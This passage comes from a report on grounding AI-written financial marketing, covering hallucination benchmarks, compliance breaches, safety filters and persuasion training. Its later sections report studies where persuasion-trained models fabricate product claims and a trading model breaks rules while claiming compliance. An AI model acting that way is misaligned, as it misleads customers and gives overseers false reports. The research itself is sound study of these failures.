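Cho and colleagues estimate from this that about 21.9% of all the chatbot's answers were hallucinations. The estimate assumes that the 434 answers were typical of the 960 and the assessors missed no hallucinations among the rest. Leaving out refusals and uncovered questions, to match the controlled test, gives a rate of about 14%, which is still roughly three or four times the rate in that test. Real customers ask vaguer questions, and a live search doesn't always find the right passage.

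For marketing, the types of error matter more than the total. The chatbot invented details more than three times as often as it got a number wrong, so a bank that concentrates on miscopied charges could miss the more common error of adding a benefit that isn't in the record. Checking the figures against the record wouldn't catch "you can withdraw at any time without penalty", because the sentence contains no figure.

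#### Reading figures from tables

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid a figure in each of a set of sentences from US companies' annual reports and asked models to restore it from the report's tables. For example, a model might have to complete "Revenue rose to [hidden] in 2023" using one cell of one table. Financial experts chose 300 figures that the models could work out from the report and sorted them by difficulty.

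| Model | Copy one figure (212) | Compare periods or categories (58) | Combine two measures (22) | Several steps (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3% | 6.9% | 9.1% | 0% |

Even the best model got about one in thirty of the simplest figures wrong. The last column covers only eight questions, so its percentages are rough.

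Many errors were in the units. A model might find the right number but write "$150" instead of "$150 million". In a larger set of 2,406 figures, correcting this kind of mistake would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. An equivalent mistake in a fund email would be writing "£86.80 a month" instead of "£86.80 a year".

Other errors came from plausible calculations that used the wrong inputs. In one case, an investor had bought 90% of a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both put the cost of the stake at $55.9 million, which is 90% of the price. The correct figure was $20.2 million because a mortgage covered much of the purchase, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro used the mortgage figure, which was in a table.

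Restoring a hidden figure is much harder than writing a fund email. These reports had about 15 tables each, and the model had to work out which number the sentence needed, whereas the fund's record has five labelled fields. The results still support having software do the sums and insert the values, because models made mistakes even when the answer was in a single cell.

#### Mixing up two sources

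A model can also attach a true fact to the wrong product. *Fin-RATE* (2026) tests models on US company filings, with some questions about one company and others comparing several. On the comparisons, the leading commercial models invented less but contradicted their evidence more often, in 1,980 cases, even though the search had found the right passages. Models specially trained on financial text did worse and hallucinated more than the other groups.

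A bank can mostly avoid this by giving the model only one product record. The risk returns if the email compares two share classes, or if the prompt includes an old campaign as a style example. The model could then combine this year's charge with last year's cashback.

#### Newer scores

Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates describe older systems. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (August 2026) reports more recent results for 20 models, with hallucination rates from 0.08% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.0% for Mistral 3. The range is wide enough that the choice of model may matter as much as the design of the system around it.

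The 0.08% counts only invented information, so Gemini was not necessarily right the other 99.92% of the time. Across all 20 models, only 9.1% of the 20,682 failures involved invented information. About 49% involved missing or partial retrieval and about 45% involved misunderstanding the text, with some failures in more than one group. Zhang and colleagues counted every incorrect value and unit, invented or not, and found that the same Gemini model got 3.3% of the simplest figures wrong. A bank that reads a vendor's hallucination rate should ask which errors it includes.

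Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model, and its successors probably make fewer mistakes. But at a rate of 0.08%, 800 of every million messages would still contain invented information.

### Errors that the sources add

Grounding can also introduce mistakes when the data is out of date. A model with no record of the charge might leave it out of the email, but a model with last year's record will state an outdated 0.50% and cite a genuine document, which makes the email more convincing and more likely to mislead.

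Faithfulness tests don't count this as an error, because the message agrees with its source. In the Korean field test, the assessors flagged answers based on outdated documents, but Cho and colleagues didn't treat them as hallucinations. A bank that monitored only hallucinations would miss these answers, although the customer receives false information either way.

Incomplete documents cause a different problem, because the model may supply the missing information itself. Joren and colleagues call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. People judged whether the passages for each of 115 difficult questions were sufficient, and several models then answered the questions.

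| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Declined, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude made the fewest mistakes by far when the passages were sufficient, but it was among the worst when they weren't. A bank that tested a model only with complete records could therefore choose one that performs badly when a field is empty. The ranking could easily change in a larger test, since only 63 questions had sufficient passages and 52 did not.

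The models also answered some questions correctly when the passages didn't contain enough information, by guessing or by using what they had learned in training. Even if a model correctly guesses a fund's charge in a marketing email, nobody has approved that figure, and the next guess may be wrong.

#### Reducing these errors

Joren and colleagues tried to train Mistral 7B to decline more often, using 2,000 examples in which they changed 400 of the answers to "I don't know", but it didn't work. On the Musique questions, the trained model declined at most about 2% of the time, compared with 11.8% before training, and about 75% of its answers were wrong. FinRAG-12B, a banking model trained on nearly 100,000 examples, did learn to decline, so the method may need far more data.

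A separate filter worked better. It combined the model's confidence with a second model's judgement of whether the passages were enough to answer the question, and held back the answers most likely to be wrong. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%, depending on the model and the questions.

For product terms, a bank can use the simpler check for empty fields, but this check misses instructions that require information the record doesn't contain. If a marketer adds "mention how well the fund has performed" and the record has no field for performance data, the record can pass the check and still lack the data to follow the instruction. The check should therefore also compare the record with each campaign's instructions and block any instruction that requires a missing field.

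### How far the results apply to a 50-word offer

The benefit of supplying the facts should carry over well to financial marketing, and may be larger than in any of these tests. A model can answer many general-knowledge questions from memory, so it does fairly well on them without grounding, but its training data won't include a charge that the bank set last week.

The errors that remain carry over unevenly:

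| Evidence | How well it applies | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in legal tools (Magesh and colleagues) | Poorly | Legal answers are longer and depend on interpretation |
| Wrong figures from tables (Zhang and colleagues) | Poorly | The fund record is short and labels each value |
| Invented details in a financial chatbot (Cho and colleagues) | Fairly well | A persuasive email also tempts the model to add benefits |
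| Wrong answers from insufficient passages (Joren and colleagues) | Well, unless software checks the record | An empty field leaves the same kind of gap |

The closest result in form is probably the sleep-tracking company's, where a model turned a few prepared facts into a short text and got 0.7% of its numerical claims wrong. If each figure in an offer had the same chance of being wrong, about 3.5% of offers with five figures would contain at least one mistake. Placeholders would prevent most of these mistakes, but not invented benefits. Amazon's reviewers still rejected 2.79% of the advertisements that MarketingFM wrote from real product details, though rarely because a figure was wrong.

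All these rates come from models that weren't also adapting the text to a customer profile. Adapting it made answers less accurate in most of the personalisation experiments, so a fund offer could be somewhat less accurate than you would expect from its short record.

The 50-word limit means an offer contains fewer claims that could be false, but it also leaves less room for the terms. The fund's risk warning takes 16 words, the cashback sentence with both its conditions takes 19, and "The charges are 0.70% a year" takes 6. That leaves 9 words to introduce the fund and persuade the customer to read on. A model can save 7 words by dropping the cashback condition "and keep it invested for 12 months", and the message would still get full marks on most tests of faithfulness.

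## Does grounding reduce compliance breaches?

Grounding should prevent breaches caused by false terms or missing warnings. It is much less likely to prevent misleading claims or unapproved advice, and a detailed customer profile may even make unapproved advice more common. No published experiment seems to have had compliance staff count the breaches in financial offers written with and without grounding, so most of the evidence comes from tests of chatbots, compliance checkers and simulated sales.

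### The breaches it should prevent

An invented term such as "no fees in your first year" is usually a compliance breach as well as a factual error. Giving the model the product record makes invented terms rarer, so it should also reduce these breaches.

Approved wording helps in a similar way. If the prompt includes the risk warning, the model can copy it instead of writing a softer one, and software can check that the draft contains it. The bank can also include the rules in the prompt. If they state that mentioning a monthly payment triggers other disclosures, the model is more likely to include those disclosures. The model may still write a breach, but reviewers can compare the draft with a dated record, which can help them catch the breach before the bank sends the message.

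It is unclear what share of all breaches these measures cover. Amazon's MarketingFM sometimes exaggerated a product's benefits even when its prompt included real product details.

### A misleading message with no wrong figure

Suppose the model has the fund's full product record and writes:

> Get £100 when you invest in our fund. You can invest from your account today.

The £100 is the right amount, the fund is open to this customer, and someone with £12,400 could well receive the cashback. A checker that compares amounts would pass the message. But a customer who invests £2,000 gets no cashback, and neither does one who invests £5,000 and withdraws it after 11 months. The message also omits the charges and the risk. If the fund falls by 10% in its first year, a customer with £5,000 in it loses about £535 including charges, or about £435 after the cashback.

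Adding the condition makes the offer accurate: "Invest £5,000 or more, keep it invested for 12 months and get £100." The message would still break the UK rules, because it emphasises a benefit without a fair and prominent indication of the risk.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes three ways to deceive: fabricating something false, omitting something relevant, and distorting the picture with statements that are technically true. Checking a message against a product record helps most with fabrication. Required-text rules catch omissions, but only of text that someone has listed. Distortion is harder to catch because a message can contain every required sentence and still mislead, for example by putting the headline "£100 is waiting for you" above a paragraph of conditions.

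*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls true but misleading statements "paltering". One of its examples, written by GPT-4o-mini, praises a fund's strong past returns but omits its high risks. Such statements are also hard to count. In the paper's two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, people barely agreed on which texts contained paltering or three related faults, such as vague qualifiers. Agreement was 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Compliance experts with written rules should agree more, but the measured rate of misleading messages still depends partly on who reviews them.

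### How a richer profile produces advice

As the bank supplies better data, a message becomes less likely to misstate a charge but may become more likely to give unapproved advice. Each row below adds true information about the same saver.

| Added to the profile | What the model might write | Likely status in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen offer and channel only | "The charges on £10,000 would be £70 a year." | Information |
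| Savings balance | "On your £12,400, the charges would be £86.80 a year." | Probably information |
| No withdrawals for 14 months | "You haven't needed your £12,400 for 14 months. Our fund could make it work harder." | Close to the line |
| Age 58, planning to retire | "With retirement approaching, our fund is a sensible next step for your £12,400." | Personal recommendation |

The facts in the last sentence all match the profile, but the sentence recommends the fund based on the customer's circumstances, which the profile supplies.

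Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in marketing. There is a hint in Cahyono's experiment, where a stored preference for short answers made models more likely to choose for the user without explaining the trade-off. The safest remedy is to withhold fields that could lead the model to give advice, since it can't base a recommendation on a customer's retirement if it isn't given that information.

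### Do rules in the prompt make a difference?

A bank could also put the rule against personal recommendations in the prompt. Whether this works depends on how closely models follow the rules they are given.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested this on compliance checkers. They gave five models a case and a rule, and asked whether the case complied. They then changed only the rule and asked again. The results for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, were:

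| Change to the rule | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 6.1% |
| Replaced with a rule from another field | 9.5% |
| Reversed, with "must" becoming "must not" | 8.4% |

The four general-purpose models judged 90% to 92% of cases correctly when they had the correct rule. Without the rule, their accuracy stayed within four percentage points of that level. They seem to have decided most cases from the facts and what they had learned in training.

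This is partly because many of the cases were easy. A company that leaks its customers' data has probably broken some rule, whichever rule the prompt contains. In the minority of cases where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the models did respond to the rule's content. A bank can therefore probably rely on a model to recognise "guaranteed returns" as a problem without being given a rule against it. The bank has less reason to expect the model to follow an unusual house rule, or a rule that changed last month.

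Sadhu and colleagues tested older models as checkers, not writers. *ReguSim* (2026) tested newer models that had to follow rules themselves while trading simulated Chinese shares. The rules banned short selling and reselling shares on the day of purchase, and limited daily price moves to 10%. Astra broke the rules in 8.0% of its orders, Claude Fable in 11.5% and Kimi in 11.8%. In one case, a model wrote that the price had risen by 15.4% and that the limit was 10%, then submitted a sale at that price and wrote that it had complied.

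The same case also had a problem with missing data. The trader held 900 shares but had bought 100 of them that day, so it could sell only 800. The original prompt didn't include the purchase dates, which the model needed to work out this limit. A fund email has the same weakness if the customer's profile omits a fact that determines whether they may receive the offer.

The most direct test on persuasive writing is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and Princeton. In the study, models played the prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey court. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model. A judge model then checked for 11 unacceptable tactics, including false information, misrepresentation and threats.

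In one version, the prompt defined every acceptable and unacceptable tactic. This reduced unacceptable tactics per trial by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B, compared with a prompt without the definitions. Both models are small, and the setting was a courtroom rather than a bank, but the result suggests that written rules reduce the problem only a little.

### Can retrieval make a model less safe?

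The documents in the prompt can also affect how cautious a model is. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a Bloomberg study, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions that they should have declined to answer. Each model answered once from memory and once with five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. With retrieval, eight of the 11 gave many more unsafe answers.

Unsafe documents explain only part of this. The researchers found harmful material in just 5.3% of the retrieved sets, and several models gave unsafe answers more often even when all the retrieved paragraphs were harmless.

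| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents | Unsafe answers, unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

The models sometimes used harmless information in harmful ways, and sometimes added knowledge from their training despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't fully carry over to summarising documents because the task differs from the situations covered in that training.

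A replication supports only part of this. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled which documents each of five open models received. All five gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the harmful information. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked that information, three models gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often, and Qwen 2.5 clearly more often. Random documents made all five models safer. The effect of harmless documents on the same topic therefore seems to depend on the model.

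Neither experiment closely resembles a marketing system. The bank writes the instructions for the fund email, so no user is asking for something dangerous, and the record contains only a few approved fields. Their link to finance is also weak. An and colleagues included tailored financial advice among their 16 risk categories, and Llama 3 8B became less safe in all of them, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded specialised advice.

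The explanation might still apply. A chatbot that normally avoids telling people where to put their savings may be more likely to do so when its task is to turn a customer profile and a product record into an offer. A bank could test this by giving its model the same instructions with and without the documents and comparing how many sentences amount to advice.

### General safety filters miss financial breaches

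A bank might use a ready-made safety filter to try to catch breaches that grounding doesn't prevent. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also from Bloomberg, tested four such filters on financial systems that answered questions from retrieved news and company filings.

Testers tried to make the grounded financial systems misbehave, and at least three trained annotators labelled most of the answers. They judged 772 of 7,340 answers (10.5%) unsafe, which shows that such systems can produce unacceptable answers. The rate doesn't measure how often the systems fail in normal use, because the testers were trying to cause failures. There was also no ungrounded version for comparison.

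The researchers ran each filter with its standard instructions, then added descriptions of the financial risks.

| Filter | Unsafe answers caught, standard | Unsafe answers caught, with financial risks added | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged, with financial risks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 11% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 2% | 25% | 32.8% |

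The added descriptions barely helped three of the filters. They helped ShieldGemma, but it then flagged a third of ordinary business questions. It also caught 73% of requests for financial advice or help with transactions, while the other three caught 1% to 35%. Almost none of the filters flagged "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a well-known US fund.

Developers trained these filters to detect content such as violence and hate speech, and a fund email that omits the risk of loss looks harmless by those standards. Dou and colleagues say they built FinGuard because most financial violations are breaches of specific regulatory provisions, which general lists of harms don't cover. The results also cast some doubt on An and colleagues' figures for financial advice, because their safety judge was Llama Guard 2, from the same family.

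### What happens when a model learns to sell

The tests so far did not use models trained to persuade. A bank, however, may adjust the model or the wording of its emails until they sell its products.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what this does to honesty. They gave two small models descriptions of electronic products from Amazon and asked for a sales pitch "while staying true to the provided description". This is grounding in its simplest form. Training then took three steps:

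1. The model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products.
2. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, read both and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

GPT-4o then checked for misrepresentation in pitches for another 1,024 products. The last column shows how often simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

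| Model | Training | Pitches with misrepresentation | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.91% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Preferred pitches | 1.43% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Text feedback | 1.27% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 2.28% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preferred pitches | 2.41% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text feedback | 2.60% | 55.9% |

In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch didn't include the case material. After training on preferred pitches, its pitch included "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described the case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

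The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3-point gain came from Llama trained on preferred pitches, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14% rise came from training on text feedback and amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained models had identical scores.

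A repeat with customers described by age, income and education gave clearer evidence. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training on text feedback, and every check of the trained model found more misrepresentation than any check of the original. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Only 38 people made these choices, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent choices. Overall, the increase in misrepresentation was small but probably not due to chance.

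#### Larger effects in later tests

Other experiments found much larger effects. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B as a shopping assistant that could see a table of product features, while the customer could see only the prices. When the table showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, training the model to maximise the user's immediate satisfaction raised the share of answers claiming the product had it from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the table left the feature blank, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

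The correct data was in the prompt both times. The researchers also measured what the model treated as true, and concluded that it had become less likely to report the facts faithfully, though not much worse at identifying them.

Wei and colleagues found a similar result in a courtroom experiment with a fixed set of evidence. They rewarded the model for increasing the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt, measured from 0 to 1. Over 100 training steps, the average shift in a sceptical juror's belief reached 0.86 for both models, having started at 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for the larger Qwen3-8B. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The fabrication also carried over to a simulation in which the model had to persuade a buyer to view a house, a task it hadn't trained on.

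The model still used unacceptable tactics when the prompt defined them, even though its written reasoning correctly identified which ones were prohibited. Training it to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at identifying them when asked, but it used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

Changing the reward worked better. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, it became:

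reward = final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of unacceptable tactics

Suppose an honest argument moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.6, and adding a fabrication moves the juror to 0.8. The fabrication raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.7 without the penalty, but lowers it to 0.4 with the penalty. After 200 steps of training with the penalty, unacceptable tactics fell by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one, and both models were about a quarter more persuasive than at the start. The penalty worked better against pressure than against distortion, but distortion is the more relevant problem for a fund email. The penalty also depends on a judge that can recognise a misleading claim, and existing detectors are weak at this.

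These experiments used small models, but the pattern also appears in other tasks. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception in bargaining models that researchers had evaluated and trained for financial gain. Wei and colleagues also cite a simulated vending business in which Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, used unacceptable tactics to get better prices from suppliers.

#### The same pressure without training

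A bank can create this pressure without training a model. If it sends two versions of an email and keeps the one that sells better, it selects messages in the same way as El and Zou's simulated customers. "Get £100 when you invest" will probably attract more clicks than the version with the condition and the warning. After a few rounds, the bank could unintentionally end up with its most misleading wording.

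Locking the terms limits the damage because every version then contains the condition and the warning, but the winning version may still be the one that draws the least attention to them. So the bank should check the winner again before using it widely, and compare how well customers understand each version as well as how often they click.

### What vendors and banks report

Some vendors claim large improvements in compliance. In May 2025, Persado, a US company that sells marketing software to banks, launched Marketing Compliance AI, which compares a draft with the relevant regulations, flags problems and suggests replacement wording. In its launch announcement, Persado (2025) says that marketers using the product reduce review time by 90% and compliance rejections by 85% on average.

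The announcement doesn't give the number of banks or messages behind these averages, the period they cover, or the earlier rejection rate. It also doesn't define a rejection, which could mean anything from a missing comma in a disclaimer to a false interest rate. The figures appeared on the day of the launch, so they presumably come from trials or earlier customers. They are also for a checker that rewrites drafts, so they would be weak evidence about grounding even if the method were clear.

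Rejections are also a poor measure of breaches. Suppose 100 of a bank's drafts break a rule, and its reviewers catch 60 of them and miss 40. The bank then buys a tool that fixes 51 of the 60 before the reviewers see them. Rejections fall from 60 to 9, an 85% reduction. This saves the reviewers a lot of work, but the same 40 breaches still reach customers.

The claim could be true, since many rejections probably involve simple faults that software finds easily, such as a missing disclosure. But a bank that wants to rely on the figure should ask for the rejection rates before and after, and for an independent review of the messages that passed.

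Banks have said more about sales than about compliance. In 2016, JPMorgan Chase began working on credit card and home loan marketing with Persado, whose software then assembled messages from a database of more than a million words and phrases. In an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the bank's marketing chief said of the rewritten copy and headlines that "they worked", referring to customers' response. The results Nordqvist describes from a bank's field experiments also concern how many customers took up an offer.

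### Why few complaints don't mean few breaches

Complaints are a possible source of more independent evidence. In the UK, customers who can't settle a dispute with a financial firm can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) reported in its February response to the Mills Review that it was receiving "very few complaints about a firm's use of AI". It also cited a Bank of England and FCA survey in which about three quarters of UK firms were using AI.

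This is mildly reassuring, because a large and obvious failure would probably have produced complaints. But it is weak evidence about misleading marketing, because a customer who reads "Get £100 when you invest" doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote it. If they complain, it will be about the missing £100, and the case may never be linked to AI.

The harm also takes time to appear. The cashback condition lasts 12 months, so a customer who invested in January may not discover the problem until the following year. A customer who didn't understand the risk may notice only when the market falls. Many others will never notice, or will decide that £100 isn't worth the effort.

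A rough calculation shows how many breaches can disappear this way. The percentages are invented, but none of them is extreme.

| Stage | Share who reach it | Number of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Receive an email in the campaign | – | 330,000 |
| Receive a misleading version | 1% | 3,300 |
| Invest because of it | 10% | 330 |
| Later realise that it misled them | 20% | 66 |
| Complain to the bank | 10% | About 7 |
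| Take the complaint to the ombudsman | 10% | Fewer than 1 |

All 3,300 misleading emails broke the rules when the bank sent them, whether or not anyone lost money, but the ombudsman would probably never see a case about them.

The figures also leave out some harmful advice from AI, because the ombudsman can't consider complaints about financial advice from unregulated firms or AI platforms. It wants the FCA to require regulated firms to explain clearly how AI contributed to an outcome, and to clarify what records they must keep. Without those records, a customer who complains may not be able to find out whether the model, the product record or a member of staff caused the problem.

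Enforcement figures have a similar weakness. The FCA and FINRA apply the same standards to a promotion whether a person or a model wrote it, so a regulator can penalise a misleading email without establishing whether AI was involved. A count of cases that mention AI would therefore miss some cases that AI caused, as well as every breach that regulators didn't discover.
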